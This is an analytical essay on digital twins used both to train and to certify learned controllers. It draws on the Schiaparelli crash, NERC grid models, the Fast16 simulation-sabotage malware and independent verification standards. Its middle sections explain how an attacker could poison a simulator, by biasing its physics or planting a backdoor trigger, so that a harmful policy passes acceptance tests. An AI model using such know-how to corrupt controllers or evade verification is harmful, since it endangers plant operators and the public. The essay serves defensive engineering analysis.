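Shared models have also caused trouble in control systems designed without machine learning. Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, crashed on Mars in October 2016. Its engineers had used one simulator of the descent both to develop the guidance and control system and to verify it. The official inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), describes this simulator as the "unique tool" for verifying landing performance before the landing attempt. The engineers ran it many times with varied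 conditions and used the results to set their design margins.

The simulator's parachute model left out *area oscillation*, in which a parachute opening at supersonic speed repeatedly narrows and widens, sharply changing its pull on the lander. When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung so fast that its rotation sensor reached the top of its range. The inquiry concluded that area oscillation alone could explain this swinging.

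The sensor then set a warning flag. While the flag was on, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The result was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander nearly upside down in the software's calculations and made the calculated altitude negative. The software released the parachute early, fired the landing engines for three seconds and switched them off at a height of about 3.7 km. Schiaparelli hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

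The flaw in the parachute model became apparent only after the crash. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the descent with its own, more detailed parachute model, the rotation exceeded the sensor's range in many runs. Earlier wind-tunnel tests and NASA flights also suggested that the engineers should have expected such violent motion.

ESA's engineers had a second test facility, a bench with flight-like electronics, but its parachute model left out the same disturbances, and it couldn't feed simulated motion into the rotation sensor. A high-altitude drop test, which the project had cancelled, would have missed the problem too, because the parachute would have opened below the speed of sound.

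The missing oscillation was one of four root causes. The inquiry also blamed how the software handled the sensor's warning, a lack of safeguards against errors of this kind, and poor control over subcontractors and delivered hardware. Before the flight, the simulator had already shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but the engineers did not examine the worst conditions around that result. Schiaparelli is therefore good evidence that a shared simulator can let a design error through verification, but not that a separate simulator would have saved the mission.

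### How often such flaws escape

We can't tell from these cases how often a simulator's flaw gets an unsafe controller into service, because people only report the flaws they discover. Schiaparelli's flaws nearly went undiscovered. The engineers believed the sensor's warning flag would last 15 milliseconds. Tolker-Nielsen writes that if it had, the landing would probably have succeeded, and investigators would probably never have found the other root causes, including the parachute model.

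A related limit of the robot experiments is that the researchers could run every policy on the real machine, including the bad ones, and each navigation run took only about six minutes. At a pump station, by contrast, a sound controller and a falsely accepted one can have the same operating record until a rare storm exposes the error in the twin. The robots' failure rates are also not a valid estimate for infrastructure, since the machines, the simulators and the amount of outside checking all differ.

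Solar plants, wind farms and batteries connect to the electricity grid through *inverters*, electronic converters whose software determines how the plant reacts to a disturbance. Before such a plant connects, grid planners simulate its behaviour with a model that the owner supplies. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, reviewed ten disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut their output by a total of nearly 15,000 megawatts (NERC, 2025). It named poor models and poor study practices as contributing causes. Where its investigators examined the models used in the connection studies, they found that the models had not accurately represented how the plants behaved.

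NERC doesn't say that manufacturers used the same models to design the inverter controls, so this is evidence that the approval process used wrong models, not that one model filled both roles. Using data for 150 plants, NERC checked whether the settings that owners reported for their equipment matched those in the grid-wide model. For the switch that determines whether a plant responds to changes in grid frequency, 87% matched. For the setting that determines how strongly a plant cuts its output when the frequency is too high, only 30% did.

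A simulation that uses the wrong setting can't reliably predict how the plant will respond. But this doesn't mean that 70% of the plants were unsafe. Some mismatches may be harmless, and others may be survey errors, because many owners had trouble finding their own settings.

A new NERC standard, PRC-028, requires many of these plants to record what happens during disturbances, partly so that engineers can check the models against real behaviour. pv magazine's *Inverter-based resource performance history leads to US regulatory change* (2026) links the new rules to a 2022 event near Odessa, Texas, in which a routine fault led to the loss of 2,555 megawatts of generation.

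## Planted changes that shape the controller and survive its tests

The wall-sliding of Habitat's robots and the omission of area oscillation from Schiaparelli's parachute model were unintentional. Someone with access to a twin could plant similar faults deliberately, in two quite different ways.

An attacker can bias the simulated physics or train in a backdoor. In the first case, the attacker changes the delays, flows or other properties of the simulated plant, and training produces a policy that doesn't suit the real plant and goes wrong in normal operation. In the second, the physics can stay correct, and the policy runs the real plant well until a trigger appears. Measurements on the plant can expose biased physics but won't reveal a backdoor, so an owner needs separate defences against the two.

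The attacker could be the twin's supplier, a contractor who maintains it, or an intruder on the owner's network. In *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), the US standards institute NIST expects engineers to build twins from shared libraries of definitions, which are formal descriptions of kinds of equipment. Anyone who manipulates a definition can deceive or corrupt the systems that use it. If one twin both trains and certifies a controller, those systems include the training program and the acceptance test.

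### Biased physics

The tank with the wrong delay could also be an example of sabotage. Its real delay is 2.5 seconds. Training sets the gain to K = 0.739/d, where d is the delay in the twin, and the real level becomes unstable when K × 2.5 exceeds 1.571. An attacker who knows this can calculate that any twin delay below about 1.18 seconds will produce a controller that makes the real tank unstable.

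The attacker could also cause less obvious damage by setting the twin's delay to 1.25 seconds, so that training chooses a gain of 0.591. The real level still settles, but only after a long series of swings, and the squared error is nearly five times what the right gain would give. The valve would wear out early, without a dramatic failure to prompt an investigation.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, work out the general theory. Their attacker chooses a target policy π† and looks for the smallest change to the training environment that makes this policy the best one there:

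ρ(π†, M̂) ≥ ρ(π, M̂) + ε for every other policy π

Here M̂ is the changed environment, ρ is a policy's average reward per step, and ε is a safety margin for the attacker. A learning algorithm that works properly will then find π† by itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know which algorithm the victim uses.

The inequality also applies to an acceptance test that uses the same changed environment and the same reward. The attacker's policy will beat every correct policy by at least ε on average, so an owner who trained ten correct controllers for comparison would still choose the harmful one.

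The attacker can't always get the policy they want. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that changing the rewards can make any target policy optimal, but they find that doing this by changing the dynamics (how the plant responds to actions) is much harder and sometimes impossible. A twin's owner may well calculate the reward in separate code, which leaves the attacker only the dynamics. In the tank, for example, a negative gain would push the level away from its target. No delay can make a negative gain the best choice, so an attacker who can change only the delay can't get training to produce one.

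The proofs also assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that the attacker knows the original environment exactly. A real plant has continuous temperatures and flows, and even its owner doesn't know exactly how it behaves. A later paper, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), extends the theory to attackers who change rewards and dynamics together, but its experiments don't show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable.

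Engineers may also correct a wrong delay when they calibrate the twin against the plant's records. A careful attacker would therefore falsify the twin's behavior only under conditions that the records don't cover.

Suppose all the pumps in a station deliver 500 litres a second, and the sump hasn't filled above four metres since records began. The attacker changes the twin so that the pumps deliver 700 litres a second above that level. The twin still matches every record. In training, the policy learns to save electricity by letting the sump fill before it starts all the pumps, because in the twin they can always catch up. Then a storm brings in 600 litres a second. The water level falls in the twin, but in the real sump, which has a floor area of 50 square metres, it rises by 12 centimetres a minute. The policy would pass an acceptance test with this storm if the test ran in the same twin.

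### Fast16

A real case of someone secretly falsifying engineering simulations in this selective way came to light in April 2026, when the security company SentinelOne published an analysis of *fast16*, malware whose files carry dates from July and August 2005. SentinelOne's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), said it was meant to produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". They named three simulation programs as possible targets but had not confirmed any of them.

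Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis published the following month, identified two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN. Engineers use both programs to simulate crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. Symantec found three methods of tampering in the malware. Two first checked that the simulation included a model of high explosives, then waited until one quantity had risen to five times its starting value. Both falsified results only once the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. The densest metal, osmium, has a density of about 22.6 at normal pressure, so a simulated car crash would have come out right, as would almost any standard test an engineer might have used to check the software.

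Even then, the results changed gradually. In one method, the malware reduced the calculated stresses linearly with density, from their true values at 30 grams per cubic centimetre to 1% of those values at 60. At 33, they would have been about 10% too low. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis written before anyone had confirmed the targets, describes the same general pattern, in which the malware left small values alone and changed larger ones gradually.

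Fast16 also copied itself to other computers on the same network, but its developers built it not to spread further. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, engineers who repeated a simulation on a different computer would have got the same false result. Repeating a run on another machine is normally a sensible check for a faulty computer, but the attackers had deliberately given all the machines the same fault.

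They had also adapted the malware to as many as ten builds of the two programs. This suggests that they followed their target's software updates for years, which would have required continuing intelligence about the people using the software.

Symantec could establish these technical details from the code, but says it is unclear how the users reacted. The researchers noticed that support for one older build seems to come after support for a newer one. "One may imagine", they write, that the users saw something odd and went back to the older version, and that the attackers then targeted that version too. This assumes that the attackers added support in the order in which it appears in the code. If the guess is right, changing versions would have protected the users only until the attackers added support for the older one.

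The malware's purpose and victim are also inferred, though these inferences are stronger. Symantec concludes from the density threshold and the choice of models that the target was almost certainly nuclear weapons research. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but that he couldn't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Homeland Security News Wire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs* calls Iran a "credible target".

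Experts interviewed for Zero Day think the attackers wanted engineers to believe that successful simulated tests had failed. Albright strongly doubts that the false figures ever reached real hardware. Symantec leaves open whether the results looked like failures, successes or anomalies. An attacker who makes good designs fail in simulation wastes the victim's time. For an acceptance test, a twin that makes a bad controller pass is more dangerous, and an attacker could falsify outputs to do that just as easily.

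Albright thinks a change of 1–5% wouldn't have looked unusual to the victims on a graph. Symantec points out that altering a single output can make it inconsistent with other values that depend on it, which an expert might spot. In a pump station's twin, the equivalent check would be to add up the water. If the reported pump flow is too high but the sump doesn't empty any faster, some of the water is missing. This would catch an attacker who altered only the reported flow. It would miss the change in the earlier example, where the attacker altered the pumps themselves, because the simulated sump really does empty faster and all the water is accounted for.

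Reading the simulation programs' source code wouldn't have helped either, because Fast16 altered the programs as the computer read them from disk. The attackers didn't have to change the stored files. A twin's owner therefore has to protect the computers that run it as well as review its equations.

Fast16 deceived people who were reading simulation results. It involved no learned controller, and nobody has publicly reported a real attack on a twin in which one was trained. Stuxnet, better-known malware from the same period, injected malicious code into Siemens industrial controllers to damage uranium centrifuges in Iran, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). But those controllers were conventional, and the attack changed them in the plant itself. Fast16 is good evidence that a skilled and patient attacker could falsify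 simulations selectively, and had a reason to. It doesn't show how often anyone would try this against a learned controller.

### Backdoors from an untrusted simulator

The evidence for backdoors comes from laboratories. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who develops and releases a simulator. Victims use it to train policies for tasks they choose themselves. The attacker wants these policies to work normally but take one particular action whenever a trigger appears.

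The attacker controls the states the simulator returns and how it carries out the policy's actions. They can't see or change the rewards, and they don't need to know the task or the learning algorithm. Earlier attacks required much more access because they had to read and alter the rewards, which in some cases meant getting malware into the memory of the victim's training computer.

A digital twin's supplier would be in a stronger position than this attacker, because it knows which plant the twin represents and can probably guess what the owner will reward.

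Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on three standard simulated control tasks: Half Cheetah (a running body), Hopper (a one-legged body), and Reacher (an arm that has to touch a point). They then built two tasks for real robots. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot waits for another to cross before driving on. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table.

They measured *attack success* as the share of states in which the policy, shown the trigger, takes the attacker's action or one very close to it. To see whether the policy still did its job, they compared its ordinary score (its total reward without the trigger) with that of policies trained in a clean simulator.

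| Task | Attack success | Ordinary score, backdoored policies | Ordinary score, clean policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

All these figures, including those for the two robot tasks, come from simulation and are averages over five training runs per task. In Half Cheetah the backdoored policies scored 108 points (6%) lower than the clean ones, but the standard deviation was about 100 points in both groups, so the difference could easily be chance. In Hopper and Reacher the backdoored policies did slightly better. An owner who had only a backdoored policy would have no reason to think its score was low.

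The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps, and the simulator interfered with a further 0.2–2.3%, depending on the task. In Hopper, a trigger in only 0.25% of steps still gave a success rate of about 87%. The attack was less reliable in some other settings. With a different learning algorithm on the video game Breakout, a trigger in 0.3% of steps gave 74% success, and Rathbun and colleagues had to raise the share to 1% to reach 90%.

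If one training step in a hundred is altered, an engineer who looks at 300 steps chosen at random has a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. Recognising it is harder. Rathbun and colleagues argue that an attacker's changes could pass for ordinary domain randomisation.

The researchers then put the trained policies on the two physical robots. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in view of the camera. When the foam was absent, the wheeled robot waited its turn and the larger one delivered the ball. The wheeled robot drove into the other robot when the foam was present, and the larger one spun to the left, hit a wall and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe they were the first to show such a backdoor on a real robot, though *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), from a month earlier, also reports one on a small wheeled robot.

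These demonstrations show that the behaviour can survive the move from simulation to hardware, but not how reliably, because the paper offers only recorded runs and gives no success rate for the physical robots. The researchers also made the real rooms nearly identical to the simulated ones and surrounded them with plain walls to keep out distractions.

A similar caveat applies to the three standard tasks, where the trigger was an artificial extra input that never occurs in normal operation. This probably made it easy for the policy to recognise. A cooling plant has no spare input for this purpose, so the attacker would need a trigger that real sensors can produce and a way to make it appear, such as tampering with a humidity sensor. Without later access to the plant, the attacker would have to choose a condition that occurs naturally and wait for it.

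Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that directly applies. Some methods for cleaning up or detecting backdoored policies need examples from a clean environment for comparison, but the victim has only the altered simulator. Some of the same researchers had also shown in earlier work that attackers can evade these methods. For now, Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators that are open-source or developed in-house, so that somebody can examine the code. They acknowledge that this isn't infallible. One reason, as fast16 shows, is that the code a computer runs may differ from the code an engineer has read.

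### Testing a backdoored policy in a clean simulator

An owner who distrusts a twin might test the finished policy in a second simulator that the attacker has not altered. This would work immediately for the tank, because a simulator with the correct delay would show the instability.

For a backdoor, the result is different. Rathbun and colleagues prove a theorem about this, the second of two in their paper. Call the clean environment M and the attacker's version M′. A policy is *optimal* in an environment if no other policy gets a higher expected total reward there. The theorem is:

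if a policy is optimal in M′, it is also optimal in M, starting from any state without the trigger

This is because a policy can take the attacker's action when the trigger appears in M′ without losing any reward, and at all other times it faces the same task as in M. To earn the highest possible reward in M′, it therefore has to both do the real task optimally and respond to the trigger.

Suppose the second simulator reproduces M exactly and runs only ordinary scenarios. A perfectly trained backdoored policy and a perfectly trained clean one will both have the highest possible expected score there. More test episodes would reduce the sampling error but would not reveal a difference between them. The backdoored policy can therefore reach any pass mark on this score that a clean policy can reach.

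By the same argument, an acceptance test in the attacker's own simulator is even weaker. If the trigger came up during the test and the policy took the harmful action, the simulator would still show no harm and the score would stay high. An engineer would notice only by looking at the actions themselves.

The theorem assumes, roughly, that acting at random is never as good as acting well, which is true of nearly any plant worth controlling. It also covers only optimal policies, and real training stops short of the optimum, so a backdoor could lower a real policy's performance. This may have happened in Waiter, where the average score was 11% lower. Two policies with equal rewards can also behave differently. If the reward doesn't count pump starts, for example, an acceptance test that does count them might fail one policy and pass the other. But the test could just as well fail the clean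 policy, so this isn't a way to detect backdoors.

For the two kinds of planted change, then, the same tests give different results:

| | Biased physics | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Harm on the real plant | whenever the plant enters the falsified conditions, which may be all the time | only when the trigger appears |
| Test in the altered twin | passes | passes |
| Ordinary scenarios in a clean second simulator | fails, if they include the falsified conditions | passes |
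| Measuring the plant and comparing it with the twin | can expose the change | finds nothing if the physics is correct |

Testing can expose a backdoor only if the test includes the trigger. An engineer who knew the trigger could present it to the policy in any simulator that hasn't been tampered with and observe the response, but finding it by chance is very unlikely. Suppose the trigger for a cooling controller is one particular sequence of six humidity readings, each of which could take 100 values. If all sequences were equally likely, any given six readings would have a one in a trillion chance of matching. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 350 million decisions in 10,000 simulated years, so even a test that long would have only about a one in 3,000 chance of including the trigger. A sequence that jumped up and down would be even rarer, because real humidity changes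 slowly.

Searching for suspicious inputs or comparing the policy with one trained in a different simulator could work much better than random testing. Interlocks that limit what the policy can do to the plant would also reduce the damage, whatever the trigger is.

An attacker who won't have access to the sensors later can choose a trigger that occurs without further tampering, such as a rare storm. The theorem doesn't cover this trigger, because it requires the triggered states to be separate from the ordinary ones, and a rare storm is still an ordinary state. A policy that stops the pumps during the storm isn't optimal in the clean environment, and a clean simulator would show the flood as soon as somebody ran that storm. Whether the backdoor survives testing therefore depends on whether the engineers include the storm in their tests.

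## What independent verification and validation requires of shared tools

Long before anyone trained a controller in a digital twin, engineers who build spacecraft, submarines and reactors had to decide how far a tester may share the developer's tools. On critical projects they often use *independent verification and validation* (IV&V), in which a team outside the development group does its own analysis and testing. IEEE standard 1012 defines this independence, and its 2004 edition includes a rule on shared simulators.

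### People, managers and money

IEEE (2005) divides independence into three parts in an annex to that edition. *Technical independence* means the checkers took no part in developing the software and work out for themselves what the problem is and how the system solves it. *Managerial independence* means they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval. *Financial independence* means somebody outside the development organisation controls their budget, so that nobody can stop an unwelcome test by diverting its funding.

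Few projects achieve all of this, so IEEE grades the five most common arrangements:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor, which also manages the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
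| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | Developer's staff who sit in on the team's reviews and check that it follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The example is from the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a study by a committee of outside experts. The committee judged the modified form more harshly than IEEE later did, because it thought that a team directed and funded by the same organisation as the developers also lost some of its technical independence.

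The form a project needs depends on the software's *integrity level*, from 1 to 4. The level rises with the harm an error could do and with how often the plant is in a state where the error matters. Regulations generally require classical IV&V at level 4, and IEEE considers the modified form appropriate at level 3. In IEEE's sample scheme, an error that could kill people, but only in an "infrequent" operating state, belongs at level 3. A pump controller that fails only in a fifty-year storm would probably be at level 3 too. The storm's rarity would then lower the independence expected of the checkers, even though the owner relies most on the twin in rare storms.

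### The exception for simulators

Technical independence also covers tools. IEEE expects the checkers to use or develop their own test and analysis tools, separate from the developer's. It makes exceptions for basic computing tools, such as compilers, and for "system simulations where an independent version would be too costly". The checkers must run qualification tests on any shared tools to make sure the tools contain no errors that could mask errors in the software.

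A digital twin is a system simulation, and building a second one is expensive. Without the exception, an owner who used one twin for both training and acceptance would lack technical independence, no matter how many outside experts ran the test. With it, the owner can claim technical independence if the checkers have qualified the twin, so the strength of that claim depends on how good the qualification tests are.

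In the tank example, the delay is 1 second in the twin and 2.5 seconds in reality. The owner could hire a separate firm, with its own managers and a protected budget, to test the controller. This would nominally be classical IV&V, with rigorous technical, managerial and financial independence. But if the firm runs its tests in the developer's twin, the tank level will settle every time, as it did for the developers.

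In the same annex, IEEE explains that internal IV&V gets a lower technical grade because checkers who share the developers' assumptions or development environment can overlook an error that the environment hid from the developers. An outside firm that uses the developers' twin can miss errors for the same reason.

The National Research Council's committee described almost the same exception in 1993, before the 2004 edition, including the qualification tests, and listed test platforms as well as simulations. But the committee wrote that sharing was common where an independent version was "impractical", while IEEE allows it where one would be "too costly". The later wording is probably easier to satisfy, because a project can often build a second simulator but would rather not pay for it. IEEE's annex does not define "too costly" or require anyone outside the project to agree.

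IEEE also exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use from qualification testing, and considers checking their input data most important. EnergyPlus, the simulator behind the data-centre twin that Zhang and colleagues built, has had many users over many years, so a project might reasonably claim the exemption for its general equations. But the pipe lengths, chiller capacities and delays of a particular plant are input data with no such history. In a tank simulator of this kind, the wrong delay could be a single number in a configuration file.

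Use of an IEEE standard is voluntary, and IEEE labels the annex "informative", meaning that it explains the standard without adding requirements. The rule becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it. IEEE has also revised the standard three times since the 2004 edition. The current edition, IEEE 1012-2024, was published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025) and covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. A contract that relies on the exception should state which edition's wording applies.

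### NASA and the nuclear regulator

NASA has its own definition, in NASA-STD-8739.8B. *IV&V Surveillance*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, reproduces the relevant section. The managerial and financial parts closely resemble IEEE's. For technical independence, NASA requires checkers who had no part in developing the system and who form their own understanding of the problem. NASA expects their different perspective to reveal subtle errors that the developers miss. The definition does not mention tools.

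By this definition, a team could do all its testing in the developer's only simulator and still be technically independent, without the qualification tests that IEEE asks for. However, NASA also requires the checkers to write down their methods, level of rigour and test environments in a plan, which the project's safety authority must agree to. A shared simulator should therefore appear in the plan, where a reviewer could object to it if they realised that sharing was a problem.

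The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still refers to the older IEEE text. Revision 2 of its Regulatory Guide 1.168 covers software for nuclear power plant safety systems. The notice of issue, *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013), endorses IEEE 1012-2004 "with clarifications and exceptions". A plant owner who follows the endorsed methods can expect NRC staff to accept those methods as a way of meeting the regulations. This general endorsement doesn't mean that the NRC would accept a shared simulator in a particular case, especially as the sharing rule is in an informative annex.

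NRC guides are also not compulsory. Applicants may use other methods if they can show that these meet the regulations, according to the NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), a draft guide issued for comment. On common-mode failure, the draft quotes a requirement that the "design and development" of a safety system address common causes that could defeat the system. The NRC now accepts some ways of doing this other than diversity, including arguments based on the size of the risk. An owner with one twin might try a similar argument, but would need evidence about how likely the twin is to hide a dangerous error.

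These guides may change soon. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to undertake a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. In July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rule that includes changes to quality assurance, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Tools that insert errors and tools that miss them

IEEE's annex doesn't specify how much testing is enough to qualify a shared tool. Aviation and industrial safety engineers have developed more detailed rules for *tool qualification*, the evidence that a tool can be relied on for a particular use. These rules start with the harm a faulty tool could do.

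A faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program, while a faulty test program can only overlook an error that is already there. DO-178B, an aviation software standard from 1992, used this difference to divide tools into development tools and verification tools, in a description that NIST quotes. Its successor, DO-178C, puts verification tools in a separate category if engineers use their results to justify skipping other work. A companion document, DO-330, defines what evidence each tool needs at five *tool qualification levels* (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The TQL also depends on how serious a failure of the aircraft software could be, from catastrophic for level A software to minor for level D.

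| What a faulty tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when engineers use its results to justify skipping other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, sorts software tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that ends up in the running program, even indirectly. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool produces output that contributes, directly or indirectly, to the program or its data. Under Part 3, engineers must assess how far they rely on each T2 or T3 tool and how it could fail. For T3 tools,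 they also need evidence that the tool meets its specification, either from a record of successful use or tests. Without this evidence, they must find another way to control failures the tool could cause.

A twin used only for acceptance tests resembles a T2 tool. If those tests replace trials on the plant, it also fits the middle row of the aviation table. A twin used for training fits the definition of T3, because it helps determine the numbers inside the policy, which are data in the controller's program. The aviation wording is less clear, because it refers to tools whose output becomes part of the software, and the training program, not the twin, writes the policy. But a careful assessor would probably still put the twin in the top row, since an error in it can make a correct training program produce a dangerous policy.

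DO-178B required engineers to qualify a tool used for both development and verification to the stricter standard for development tools, unless they could show that its two functions were partitioned, meaning that a fault in one could not affect the other. DO-330 follows a similar principle for what it calls multi-function tools. IEC 61508 defines any tool that can contribute an error to the program as T3, whatever else the tool does.

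A twin used in both roles would therefore need the stricter qualification. The owner couldn't avoid this by partitioning the training program from the acceptance test program, because both would still use the same equations. Stricter qualification gives better evidence that the twin is correct, but it doesn't provide an independent check if that evidence is wrong.

Aviation rules also require some independence in how a tool is qualified. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, an installed tool's developers should not write its tests, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024). The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the aviation standards, and its papers explain the standards but are not official guidance. For a twin, this would mean that its builders don't write the tests that qualify it.

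### What it would take to qualify a twin

The tests the forum discusses check whether a tool's functions and outputs meet its *operational requirements*, a written description of what users need from it. A compiler's requirements can refer to the definition of its programming language, which is the same in every project. But a digital twin has to match a plant, and nobody has a complete description of the plant to compare it with.

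Suppose the requirements for the tank's twin give the delay as 1 second. A tester checks the twin's results against the exact solution of the tank equation with that delay, and they agree to six decimal places. The twin has met its requirements and the tester has shown that the program solves its equation correctly, but the real delay is still 2.5 seconds. To satisfy IEEE's condition, the requirement has to refer to the real tank, for example "the simulated level must start to respond to a valve movement within 0.2 seconds of the time measured on site". To test the twin against that requirement, the tester has to move the valve on the real tank.

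The measurement doesn't have to be very precise. The trained controller makes the real tank unstable only if the real delay is more than about 2.1 times the twin's, and an engineer could rule that out in an afternoon by testing the plant with a stopwatch. Guaranteeing good control as well as stability would require a tighter limit.

A twin is harder to qualify for conditions the plant seldom reaches. A qualification test based on past records would pass the altered pump-station twin, in which the pumps deliver 700 litres a second instead of 500 once the water in the sump is more than four metres deep. On a dry day, if there is room to do it safely, the operators could switch off the pumps until the level passes four metres and then start them all. With a floor area of 50 square metres and almost no inflow, the real level would fall by 60 centimetres a minute, while the twin would predict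 84. The test takes a few minutes once the water is high enough. But the tester has to think of it, and the best reason to do so is that the new policy lets the water rise higher than the old rules did.

The checkers should look at what the trained policy does before they decide what to test in the twin. The supplier's general qualification, done before training, can't cover operating conditions that nobody expected the policy to select. The checkers should look again whenever the owner retrains the policy.

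Qualification gives less protection against an attacker. The pump test would detect falsified physics but not a backdoor. If malware like Fast16 were on the engineers' network, a tester who qualified a clean copy of the simulator elsewhere would approve a program that the engineers were not running.

### What IV&V has been worth

The case for IV&V rests more on the experience of large organisations than on measurements. Air Force representatives told the National Research Council's committee that IV&V had found errors and deficiencies their programmes would otherwise have missed. They also believed that developers worked more carefully when they knew a capable team would check their work. NASA's IV&V programme reports that new analysis methods, tools and perspectives revealed further problems in Space Shuttle and International Space Station software well after both had entered service.

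These are useful reports from people with long experience, but the NASA programme is describing the value of its own work, and neither report gives the number of errors found per dollar or separates the effect of new people from the effect of new tools. They therefore don't show that an independent team finds more errors with its own simulator than with a borrowed one, although NASA lists new tools among its reasons for success.

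Independence also has drawbacks besides its cost. The Air Force found that the further a team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach the developers. NASA notes that developers outnumber the checkers by orders of magnitude, so the checkers have to concentrate on the riskiest parts. For the Shuttle, the contractor Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when the programme identified a pressing issue. A team like this that also had to build and maintain a simulator would have less time for its other work.

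NASA has sometimes paid for a separate simulator. Its IV&V facility in West Virginia has built software simulators for several missions, including the James Webb Space Telescope, so that engineers can run the actual flight software without the spacecraft's hardware. A separate simulator is therefore practical for a spacecraft that costs billions of dollars, but a town might not be able to afford one for its pump station.

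### When a second simulator costs too much

An obvious objection to requiring a second twin is that most owners of buildings and pump stations will never pay for one. IEEE's annex largely accommodates this by allowing the checkers to share a simulator and spend their money on qualifying it. Under NASA's more general principle of "appropriate assurance", the project and the checkers balance the risks against the available resources and record their decisions, since nobody can independently check everything.

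The National Research Council's committee, by contrast, recommended widening the scope of IV&V "regardless of the cost" when an undiscovered error would be very expensive, especially when the software was changing a lot and deadlines were tight. It also observed that tight deadlines and budgets tend to make managers narrow the scope instead. Retraining a controller can change its whole behaviour at once, so a newly trained policy arguably counts as the kind of large change the committee described.

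The disagreement depends on how likely the shared twin is to contain a dangerous undetected error, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a second twin costs $500,000 and a flood would cost $100 million. The owner thinks there is a 2% chance that the shared twin contains an undetected error that will cause such a flood, and that a second twin would reveal half of these errors. The second twin then saves an average of $1 million, twice its cost. If the chance is 0.5%, it saves only $250,000, half its cost. Nobody has measured how often twins in service contain such errors, so two sensible engineers could disagree about whether the exception applies to the same pump station.

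The owner could also build a partial second twin. When reused software arrives without the usual development records, IEEE suggests that checkers write a small model of the required function, run the same tests on the model and the software, and investigate any differences. It recommends this for small functions, and warns of the cost and that an error in the model could mask a similar error in the software. IEEE expects two independent sources to make similar errors only rarely, but experiments have cast doubt on this assumption.

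The method could also work for checking a twin. A full twin of a pump station might include every pipe and valve, but whether the sump overflows in a given storm depends mainly on the inflow, the floor area, the pump flows and when the pumps start. An engineer can put these into a spreadsheet in a day. With pump flows measured on site, the spreadsheet would show the water rising in the 600-litre storm, while the altered twin showed it falling. If the engineer copied the flows from the twin instead, the spreadsheet would also show it falling.

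## Applying independent verification to a controller that was trained

When engineers write a controller, a reviewer can compare three separate documents. For a pump station, the requirements might allow each pump six starts an hour, the code would count the starts and block a seventh, and the test plan would describe a rapidly changing water level that should trigger the block. If the programmer typed 60 instead of 6, the reviewer could find the mistake by comparing the code with the requirements, without running it.

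With a learned controller, the twin takes over part of all three. It generates the experience used to train the policy. It also replaces part of the specification. Nobody wrote down the tank controller's gain of 0.739, which followed from the twin's one-second delay. In the acceptance test, the twin calculates whether the policy succeeded.

NASA's *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a research proposal for drone traffic, uses one simulator, Fe3, both to collect training data and to evaluate the trained policies. Fe3 also detects conflicts between drones. If it miscalculated the distances between them, the policy would learn from the wrong distances, and the evaluation would use the same wrong distances to count conflicts.

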